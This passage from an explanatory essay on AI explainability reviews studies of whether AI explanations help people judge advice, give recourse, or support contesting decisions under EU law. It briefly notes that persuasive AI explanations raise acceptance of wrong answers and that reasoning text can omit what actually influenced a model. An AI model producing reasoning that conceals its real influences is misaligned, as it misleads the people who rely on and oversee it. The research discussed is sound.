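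Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. That figure is too small, because the standard error must be at least 0.3 when gains and losses are distributed this way. The evidence that the average gain was not due to chance is therefore much weaker than the paper suggests.

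A bigger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters, although the researchers did compare their AI student's progress with the results of training on random positions. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. The scores could also understate what the players learned, because according to the 2023 version, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one.

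Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right. It suggests that some of the world's best players can learn from only a few examples to find moves they would have missed. It can't show how often this would work or whether ordinary players could do the same. The researchers chose champions because a new concept should be just beyond what the learner knows, and few other people are that close to AlphaZero's level.

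It is also unclear what the players learned. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, but admit that this description may not capture it and that the link between its puzzles isn't obvious. Similarly, in Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a top player describes learning from AI as developing "a gut feeling" more than reasoning through each move.

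The chess study complicates the argument for new words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim use it as a leading example of a machine concept that people could learn, but the grandmasters apparently learned without any words. A word might still help them discuss the idea afterwards, or teach it to someone who can't pick it up from four puzzles.

### Explanatory optimism

If people can learn some machine concepts, perhaps they can learn all the ones that matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this idea the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to how an intelligent system behaves, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions apply only to systems within some limit of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to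 define. Both versions also assume that people have enough time, good concise explanations, and tools to help with memory and thinking.

Networks may rely on "alien concepts", which affect a model's behaviour but which no explanation could make understandable to people. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien. For example, AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre was unfamiliar, but at least one grandmaster seems to have partly learned it. The more optimistic view is that people could understand every important machine concept if they had a good explanation, which might include new words.

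Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture. They don't argue that it is true, only that mechanistic interpretability needs it, because researchers can't explain a model if they can't understand its main concepts. That is a good reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. The chess results are weak evidence for it, because researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that another network had already learned.

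The principle draws on an analogy with computers. Given unlimited time and memory, any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, so perhaps any sufficiently general mind can follow any other's explanations. But people's time is limited. A person with pencil and paper could in principle calculate the output of Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion weights, but at one multiplication a second, each word would take more than 200 years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mean concise explanations, not calculations like this, so their case depends on whether there are explanations short enough for people to follow.

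### Limits of time and memory

Earlier research suggests that people can use only a fairly small number of concepts in an explanation. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain image classifiers using familiar, labelled concepts. Some of these methods used hundreds or even thousands of concepts, but in their studies with people, explanations became much less useful beyond 32. They also found that the concepts were often harder for a model to learn than the categories they were supposed to explain.

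These concepts had ordinary names, so unfamiliar ones would probably be harder to use. A glossary could help people remember what each word means, but they would also need to understand how the concepts affect one another. With 32 concepts there are 496 possible pairs, and with 1,000 there are 499,500. Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit means that an explanation could exist and still be useless to someone who has to make a decision today. It doesn't refute explanatory optimism, which allows for more time and better tools than their participants had.

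A new word for a machine concept could give people less to keep in mind by replacing several old ones, just as "overstretched" saves a loan officer from listing income, debts and missed payments each time. But people have to learn the word first, and even world champions needed several worked examples for each concept and still missed about half of the puzzles.

People may also lack the computing power that makes a concept useful. In the 2023 version, Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero can choose complicated positions because it can calculate the moves that follow, while people often prefer a slightly worse move that is easier to follow up correctly. A player who understands one of AlphaZero's ideas could therefore still lose more games by using it.

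New words are therefore most promising for people who would use them often. A developer or loan officer who deals with the same network every day could learn a word for the pattern behind Ruth's refusal by studying applications that do and don't show it. Researchers could test whether the word helps by asking these people to predict the network's scores for new applicants, then comparing their predictions with those of colleagues who had studied the same applications without the word. Ruth will probably read only one refusal letter, so a few plain sentences about how the network scores people who put all their spending on one card would help her more than a new word.

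## Whether explanations help people judge AI answers

Someone who works with the same network every day may have time to learn its concepts, but Ruth's loan officer must decide now whether the network was right to refuse her a loan. The lender may hope that an explanation will help him.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

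Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one. Rejecting the wrong answer is enough when there are only two options, but when there are eight, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

Both terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system, confidence is how sure people are of a decision, and satisfaction is how much they like an explanation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust. The loan officer might also trust the network because it usually agrees with him, but that trust won't help him when they are both wrong.

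Agreeing with the network doesn't prove he relied on it either, since he might have refused Ruth without it. So in most of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds.

### The accuracy identity

If every question has one right answer, a person working with an AI can get it right in only two ways: by accepting a right answer or by correcting a wrong one. So

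team accuracy = a × g + (1 − a) × r

- a is the AI's accuracy.
- g is how often the person agrees with the AI when it is right.
- r is error recovery.

Suppose the network is right on 80 of 100 applications. The loan officer accepts 72 of those 80 decisions (g = 90%) and corrects 5 of the 20 wrong ones (r = 25%). He gets 77 right, three fewer than if he had accepted everything. To do better than the network alone, the wrong decisions he corrects have to outnumber the right ones he rejects.

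The identity also shows that accuracy can rise without anyone's judgement improving. In a yes-or-no task, suppose an explanation makes people agree with the AI 10 percentage points more often, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right 75% of the time, accuracy changes by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5 points. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 2 points. Researchers therefore need to report g and r separately.

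*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments, which gave little reason to expect explanations to help. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's decisions but that adding an explanation made no further difference. Another analysis, of 106 experiments, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

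### Visual puzzles

Newer experiments have tested explanations written by language models. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on university students, who earned money for each right answer. Two used picture puzzles in which students worked out the pattern in a grid and chose the missing panel from eight options.

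In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
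| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. Cohen and colleagues also break down 206 answers, apparently those where the student had first disagreed with the AI. It was right in about 52% of these cases, so the identity gives

before the explanation: 0.524 × 64.8% + 0.476 × 33.7% = 50.0%

after the explanation: 0.524 × 62.0% + 0.476 × 33.7% = 48.5%

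Error recovery stayed at 33.7%, so the explanations didn't help students correct the AI's mistakes. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups of 20, and each student attempted ten puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a paragraph, a heatmap or the probability that the network gave each option. Students working alone scored 24.6%, while the four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The scores of those four groups did not differ significantly.

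Students who read Claude's paragraphs recovered from 16.2% of its errors (13 of 80), compared with 37.5% (30 of 80) for those who saw DCNet's probabilities. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers. The result is at most weak evidence that fluent text hides mistakes, because the test across all four groups gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold. The researchers also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so one set may have contained errors that were easier to spot.

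### Law-school questions

The third experiment used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered ten questions with four options each and got six right. Cohen and colleagues again used groups of 20.

| What students saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
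| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

For the last row, the identity gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. This was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Compared with seeing the answer alone, students gained 16 points from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Persuasion alone would have led students to accept more right answers but correct fewer wrong ones, so the explanations probably helped them judge the answers or work out the questions themselves.

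The result is striking, but it comes from 80 students and ten questions. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these questions students would have solved unaided. The paper reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying mistake. Separate pairwise tests also support the advantage in accuracy, but it is uncertain whether the difference in error recovery is statistically significant. Even the best group missed more than half of the AI's errors.

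Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual ones. Another possible reason for the different results is that they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options, but asked Claude only to explain its best choice. A student who reads a comment on every option may recognise the right one even when ChatGPT-5 has chosen another. The two experiments also used different models, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is impossible to tell which difference mattered.

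### More agreement without better judgement

Mishra and colleagues tested explanations on 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether 16 asking prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Some also saw split advice, meaning one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and some saw written explanations.

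| What people saw | Agreement when the AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With split advice | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by 5 points from the first row to the last. Agreement with right answers rose by 9.6 points, but error recovery fell by 8.4, so people were mostly agreeing more often. All four groups would have done better by accepting every AI answer, for a score of 75%.

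Explanations improved accuracy overall, and their effect on error recovery was too small to distinguish from chance. That might satisfy a lender that cares only about the number of right decisions. But if the network became less accurate, people's extra agreement with it could start to do harm.

When the two verdicts matched, people accepted 80.0% of right answers with the split advice, compared with 70.8% when they saw only the overall verdict, but their error recovery fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. A match did not make the answer more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the listings so that GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts matched or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were not independent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing people the conflict made almost no difference.

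Participants never found out whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn how much weight to give a match or a conflict. But lack of feedback doesn't explain every disappointing result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people received feedback after each decision. They used GPT-4o's predictions to judge whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

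Accuracy was about the same in all four conditions. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and exploratory results suggest that much of the increase came from accepting wrong predictions. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, making the explanations more persuasive didn't increase reliance further. The extreme versions used exaggerated language, which may have put people off.

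### Noticing flawed reasoning

People can catch a wrong answer by noticing a fault in the argument for it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one moral scenario each, with a picture, an AI's verdict and its written reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. They asked participants whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

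| Reasoning | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they can notice a missing step only if they know what should be there. Some people may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Missing steps were the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning from six AI models, so the errors people overlook most often may also be the ones they encounter most.

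People also reported errors less often when explanations were written in a confident tone (40.5% of explanations) than when they used words like "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%). Their trust in the system was nearly the same in both cases, so a trust survey would not have revealed the problem.

People who missed a planted error trusted the AI about as much as people who were shown reasoning without one. They may have trusted it because they missed the error, or they may have read less carefully because they already agreed with the verdict. The study measured whether people noticed errors, not whether they made better decisions. It also asked them directly about errors, which ordinary readers may not think to look for.

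*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for laying out reasoning. Fifty people looked for errors planted in the reasoning. Three of the formats appear here.

| Format | People who preferred it overall | Found the planted error | Saw an error in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
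| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats that make errors harder to judge. The preference is a difference of only two people, and the gap in false alarms is about three. The difference in finding errors is more impressive, but they report no significance tests, and not every format included errors from all three types of problem. People also rated the plain steps easiest to understand, so those ratings were a better guide than their preference to which format helped them judge errors.

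### Evidence from radiology

The most favourable results come from doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or as part of a list of five possible diagnoses.

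Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors being better able to judge whether the AI was right.

The rest of their data only partly supports this explanation. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also raised its diagnostic accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could raise radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points if they accept nearly every correct diagnosis. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but not when they kept only the cases where it was equally accurate in every format. The second comparison also removed cases where AI help could have made the most difference.

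When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists accepted it 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning. If they saw the plain diagnosis with brief comments, they accepted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the comments were correct. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have helped them reject errors. Radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses did worse, accepting between 63.3% and 80.0% of wrong first choices.

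For brain scans, marking the image may help more. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) had 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees look for bleeding in 50 scans. Each person reviewed every scan three times: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on harder cases with bleeding.

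*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The AI was right in 80% of cases. When it was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from, say, 80% to 88%. That figure excludes the cases where the AI was wrong, and it doesn't measure the value of the annotations, because some of the gain must come from the prediction itself.

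Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. When an AI is right 80% of the time, a one-point drop in how often doctors accept its right answers lowers their overall accuracy four times as much as a one-point drop in how often they correct its wrong ones. An explanation that only persuades doctors to accept right answers could therefore be valuable, provided it doesn't make wrong ones much more convincing.

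Other studies suggest that this proviso matters. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that explainable AI advice helped doctors who don't specialise in X-rays, but only when the advice was correct. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers a study of breast scans in which radiologists saw heatmaps of where the AI had focused. It warns that AI errors can become more persuasive. A heatmap can highlight a plausible area even when the diagnosis is wrong.

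### When checking is cheaper than solving

These results may be mixed because explanations help when they make an answer easier to check than to work out. Suppose an AI tells you that 8,633 isn't a prime number. Working this out yourself could take dozens of divisions. If the AI adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, you can check with one multiplication. If it says instead that numbers of this size are rarely prime, the explanation is true and easy to follow, but you still can't tell whether the answer is right.

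This checkability hypothesis draws on two earlier papers. Lim and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2024) for the claim that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) for the claim that people verify only when it takes little enough effort. According to *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were as complex as the task. Paying people for right answers also reduced overreliance.

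Several of the newer results fit the idea that explanations help when they let people check the answer. An explanation of a used car's price or a student's prospects doesn't let the reader confirm the answer, and explanations in those experiments mainly increased agreement with the AI. Mishra and colleagues wrote that their explanations described how the system reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. An annotation on a brain scan, by contrast, shows a doctor where to look for the bleeding. Contradictions are also easier to find than missing steps, and people in Park and colleagues' study found far more of the contradictions.

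The law questions fit the hypothesis less well. A reader can compare ChatGPT-5's comments with the passage, which should make checking fairly easy. But the experts' explanations were also short and in plain words, and students who read them scored 17 points lower. The picture puzzles are also hard to explain. If a paragraph states that each row gains one shape, a student can check this by counting, yet the paragraphs didn't improve accuracy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into pictures takes effort, which could reconcile this result with the hypothesis. But if that effort had turned out to be small, the law questions could equally have been cited as the success.

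None of these newer experiments measured how much effort checking took, so researchers can decide afterwards that an explanation was easy to check if it helped and hard to check if it didn't. A fair test would use the same questions and AI answers for everyone and vary only how long the explanation takes to check. Researchers would time people who check the answers and others who solve the questions alone, then compare error recovery. They would also need to know whether the check can expose a wrong answer. For example, reasoning text that leaves out what influenced a model can support the wrong conclusion even if every sentence passes a quick check.

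### When the reader can't check

Some alternatives to explanations change how people decide. One is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice, for example by requiring their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improved how people relied on AI. It takes more effort, and many people may dislike it. Second opinions also helped in some of the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, while explanations based on features or similar examples had no clear effect. Mishra and colleagues cite work in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI reduced reliance whether or not the AI was right, so second opinions may only make people more cautious.

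The AI can also indicate which answers deserve attention. Cohen and colleagues tried a rule on the puzzle answers from the group that saw probabilities. It accepted the network's answer if its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise used the student's answer. This would have scored

0.6 × 95.0% + 0.4 × 31.2% = 69.5%

compared with 60.5% for the students themselves and 60% for the network. The researchers set the threshold before looking at the students' performance, but they calculated the result from existing answers and haven't tried the rule on new people. It also depends on the network being less certain when it is wrong. ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers to the law questions very high probabilities, so the same rule would have accepted many of them.

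Ruth's loan officer can easily check part of her explanation. If one of the reasons listed is that she uses 80% of her card limit, he can look at her latest statement and correct the figure if it is wrong, but he can't check whether she would repay the loan. The lender could tell him how often the network has been right about similar applicants, which would help him decide which cases to examine closely. But the lender has repayment records only for people who received loans, so it knows least about how often the network's refusals are wrong.

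## Explanations for people who want to change or contest a decision

The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the network's refusal, but Ruth, the applicant, has different aims. She may want to understand why the lender refused her, find changes she could make that would reverse the decision (known as recourse), or contest the decision by showing that it was wrong. An explanation that helps with one of these aims may not help with the others.

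Suppose the lender's records are missing an account that Ruth opened years ago under a previous surname, so her credit history appears to be only two years long. The lender could truthfully tell her any of three things.

| What the lender tells Ruth | Does she learn why? | Does she learn what to change? | Could she spot the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your card use lowered your score by 14 points | Yes, in part | No, because it gives no target | No |
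| You would have reached 60 points with 35% card use | Yes, in part | Yes | No |
| We used these four figures, including a credit history of two years | No, because it doesn't show which figures mattered | No | Yes |

The counterfactual could even lead her to spend months using her card less when correcting the record might have been enough. She could also contest the decision without finding an error in the data. She pays off her card every month, so she could argue that heavy card use doesn't mean the same thing for her as it does for most applicants.

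### A true reason that changes nothing

Suppose an office rejects any request that is missing document A or document B, and an applicant has sent neither. "Document A is missing" is true and is a sufficient reason for the rejection, because the office would reject the request whatever else it contained. But if the applicant sends only A, the office will reject the request again because B is missing. Recourse has to remove every sufficient reason. Omar had the same problem with his late payment and his overdraft, because either was enough to trigger the full deduction.

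*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives a more realistic case. US rules for public housing exclude families with net assets above $100,000, and separately exclude families who own a home they could live in. In one test case, both rules excluded the family. The language model Gemma-4-12B received the rules and the application, but its explanation included only that the family's assets were over the limit. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

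Arunkumar calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if

some application y has D(y) = ALLOW and differs from x only in the facts Δ

- x is the application that failed.
- Δ is the set of facts the explanation cites, leaving out any that define the request itself. A student who wants one kind of grant doesn't get recourse from advice to apply for another.
- D(y) is the decision that the rules give for y.

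This is equivalent to saying that Δ contains at least one fact from every reason, where a reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal. If Δ contains no fact from some reason, changing Δ leaves that reason intact, and it still guarantees refusal. Conversely, if no change to Δ helps, the unchanged facts are enough to guarantee refusal, so they contain a reason that has no facts in Δ.

One reason is therefore enough only when it shares a fact with all the others. Suppose a library lends to members, and also to visitors who show both a passport and a utility bill. Someone with none of these is refused for two reasons, "no membership and no passport" and "no membership and no bill". Joining the library removes both. The two housing rules share no fact, so dealing with one leaves the other in place.

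Unlike these rules, Ruth's network combines evidence into a score, so a large enough improvement in one feature can make up for a weakness in another. But lenders usually also have fixed rules, such as requiring proof of identity, and the network's score can't make up for failing one of those.

### How often language models make this mistake

Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Four sets control access to files or determine which software may run on shared computers. The other three are simplified versions of the US rules for food assistance, public housing and student aid. From each set, Arunkumar drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one.

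The models received the request, the decision and the rules. The standard prompt specified two to four sentences for the audit log. Another language model then listed the facts each explanation cited, and a program ran the rules to check whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. Arunkumar also listed the cited facts by hand for 200 explanations, and these lists led to the same verdict in 95% of cases.

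In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of the possible refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. The table shows how often the models' explanations gave recourse in the sampled refusals of this kind.

| Models | Range of results |
|---|---|
| Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 92–99% |
| Four open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
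| Eleven open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| Four of the open models, with more reasoning before they answered | 89–99%, up from 40–77% |

The best current models therefore rarely make the mistake when there are only two or three reasons, but they do worse as the number of reasons grows. With four or more, the commercial models scored 84% on average, and the weakest scored 76%.

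The standard prompt may have been a little unfair to the smaller models, since a note for an audit log doesn't have to help the applicant. When Arunkumar asked for an explanation addressed to the applicant, at any length, nine of the eleven smallest models gave recourse more often. Most of the gain came from the extra length. In a separate test of three models, addressing the applicant within the original four-sentence limit made almost no difference.

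### Checking whether the advice would work

The usual check on an explanation is whether its reasons are true, but when a refusal has several reasons, this check can't identify which explanations give the applicant recourse. Arunkumar measured how well it separated explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 on refusals with one reason, where a true reason is all the applicant needs, and 0.49 on refusals with several.

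Language models acting as judges had the same trouble when asked whether the reasons were correct. They gave 84–89% of the explanations one of the top two ratings, and their ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.62. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67, so this question needs a capable judge.

Arunkumar also tried to improve the explanations. Asking three small models to say exactly what the applicant should change had almost no effect. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the results of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Giving the three small models a computed list of all the reasons brought their average to 95%.

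When decisions follow written rules, computing the full list of reasons for a refusal seems the obvious solution. The agency's software can work out every reason, so a language model only has to put them into words. Arunkumar acknowledges that a full list might help an intruder who is refused access to a computer system, but a family applying for housing poses no such risk.

An explanation can cite the right facts and still give bad advice. Recourse validity only requires that some change to the cited facts would change the decision, whether or not the explanation mentions that change. Arunkumar extracted the changes that 13 models proposed to applicants and ran the rules on those. The advice worked as written in 8–56% of explanations, depending on the model, while 37–95% had recourse validity. Readers could work out some of the missing steps themselves. For example, someone who learns that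 owning a home disqualifies them can infer that they would have to stop owning it. But the study involved no human readers, so it can't show how many people would make such inferences.

### What counterfactual explanations take for granted

A counterfactual explanation describes an application that the model would accept, so it seems designed for recourse. But it doesn't describe the steps that would turn Ruth's application into that one.

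One problem is that changing one feature can change another. Suppose Ruth's only recorded account is a two-year-old card with a $5,000 limit, and her latest statement balance is $4,000. She could reach 35% by keeping her statement balance to $1,750. She could also open a second card with a $6,500 limit, because $4,000 is about 35% of $11,500. But if the lender measures credit history by the average age of a person's accounts, the new card cuts hers from two years to one. The counterfactual keeps her credit history at two years, so it doesn't show what score she would get with the second card.

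A counterfactual can also mislead applicants because their other circumstances change while they act on it. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant who has $4,000 in her account and learns that she would get the loan with $14,000. She plans to earn an extra $5,000 a year and save all of it. When she applies again at 34, her age and income will also have changed, and either change could affect the result. An explanation card could include a warning about this, which the counterfactual alone lacks.

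Some changes are also impossible. Ruth can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, and nobody can become younger. An algorithm can hold such features fixed, but it may then find no change that would help. In Arunkumar's three sets of benefit rules, 45–86% of the possible refusals with several reasons would stand whatever the applicant did, because of facts such as citizenship. These figures count every combination of facts equally, so they don't show how many real applicants are in this position. For those who are, the honest explanation is that no change would help. Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models' explanations include this.

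It is harder to program an algorithm to recognise changes that are possible in principle but unrealistic for a particular person. Some applicants could save $10,000 in two years while others on the same income could not, and the loan form may not show the difference.

Finally, a counterfactual describes the model that scored Ruth's refused application, and the lender may use a different model for her next one. Suppose she needs eight months to bring her card use down to 35%. If the lender retrains its network on newer loans in that time, the same figures might give her 57 points instead of 60.

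The advice can make retraining more likely to hurt applicants. Ruth already pays her card in full, so she could pay just before each statement and reduce her recorded card use to almost nothing. That would improve her score without making her more likely to repay a loan. If many applicants did this, low card use would become a weaker sign of a reliable borrower, and a retrained network would probably give it less weight.

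The lender could solve part of this problem by promising to honour its advice for a year. This would take no new research. The lender would lose money if applicants followed the advice and then defaulted, so it would have a reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

### Why similar people may need opposite advice

Feature scores could also serve as advice, with a positive score meaning "increase this" and a negative one meaning "reduce it". Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that such scores can't always be both recourse sensitive and robust. A method is recourse sensitive if its scores point to a change that gives the person the result they want, when such a change is within reach. It is robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores.

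To see the conflict, suppose a training grant is open to people who work at most 10 hours a week, whom it treats as students, and to people who work at least 20, whom it treats as employees. Everyone in between is refused. Each applicant can increase or reduce their weekly hours by up to six.

- Someone who works 11 hours can qualify only by working less, so their score must be negative.
- Someone who works 19 hours can qualify only by working more, so their score must be positive.
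- Someone who works 15 hours can qualify either way, so their score can be positive or negative but not zero.

As hours rise from 11 to 19, the score has to go from negative to positive. If it changes gradually, it must pass through zero, and an applicant at that point gets no useful advice even though they could qualify. If it jumps, two people with almost identical hours get opposite advice.

The proof shows that no method can have both properties for every model. It covers counterfactual explanations as well as feature scores, and Fokkema and colleagues give counterexamples for SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Some kinds of continuous model do allow recourse-sensitive scores. Another way around the problem is to offer several sets of scores, which would show the person who works 15 hours both routes.

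If only one property is possible, applicants should probably prefer recourse. The jump harms neither of the two people with similar hours, since each piece of advice works. But if they compare letters, opposite advice for nearly identical cases could look arbitrary, and they might contest correct decisions.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law deals mainly with contesting decisions. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU. It began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The firm Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

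The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give this information to a woman identified as CK, and the company objected that it was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had told her too little. The company had given her a score and said that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

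When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much the law required the company to disclose.

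In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The judgment sets limits in both directions:

- A complex formula, such as an algorithm, isn't enough by itself. Neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
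- The explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. The company can't avoid this by arguing that its system is too complicated.
- For a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

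In effect, the ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. It must describe the procedure "actually applied" rather than give a plausible story about another one, and CK must be able to follow it, so a bare formula isn't enough even if it is accurate.

The third point comes close to endorsing counterfactuals and ICE curves. But researchers usually design counterfactuals for recourse, which means helping people get a different decision, while the Court was concerned with contesting the decision, and the best explanation for one purpose can be useless for the other. The expert's examples of personal data included date of birth, address and sex. If CK learned that she would have passed had she been a man, this wouldn't help her qualify, but it would give her strong grounds for a complaint. An algorithm that holds such features fixed because people can't change them would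 never show her this.

A counterfactual also doesn't show whether the original data were right. The Court treated accuracy as a separate matter, since the GDPR already gives people access to their own data so they can check it. Ruth would need both rights, because the list of figures would reveal the missing account and the explanation would help her judge whether it mattered.

The judgment leaves open how a company should choose among possible counterfactuals, and whether one is enough. If several facts were each enough for a refusal, changing only one of them would make no difference. A company could then truthfully tell CK that a different address would not have changed the result, and she might wrongly conclude that her address didn't count against her.

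### Article 86 and its start date

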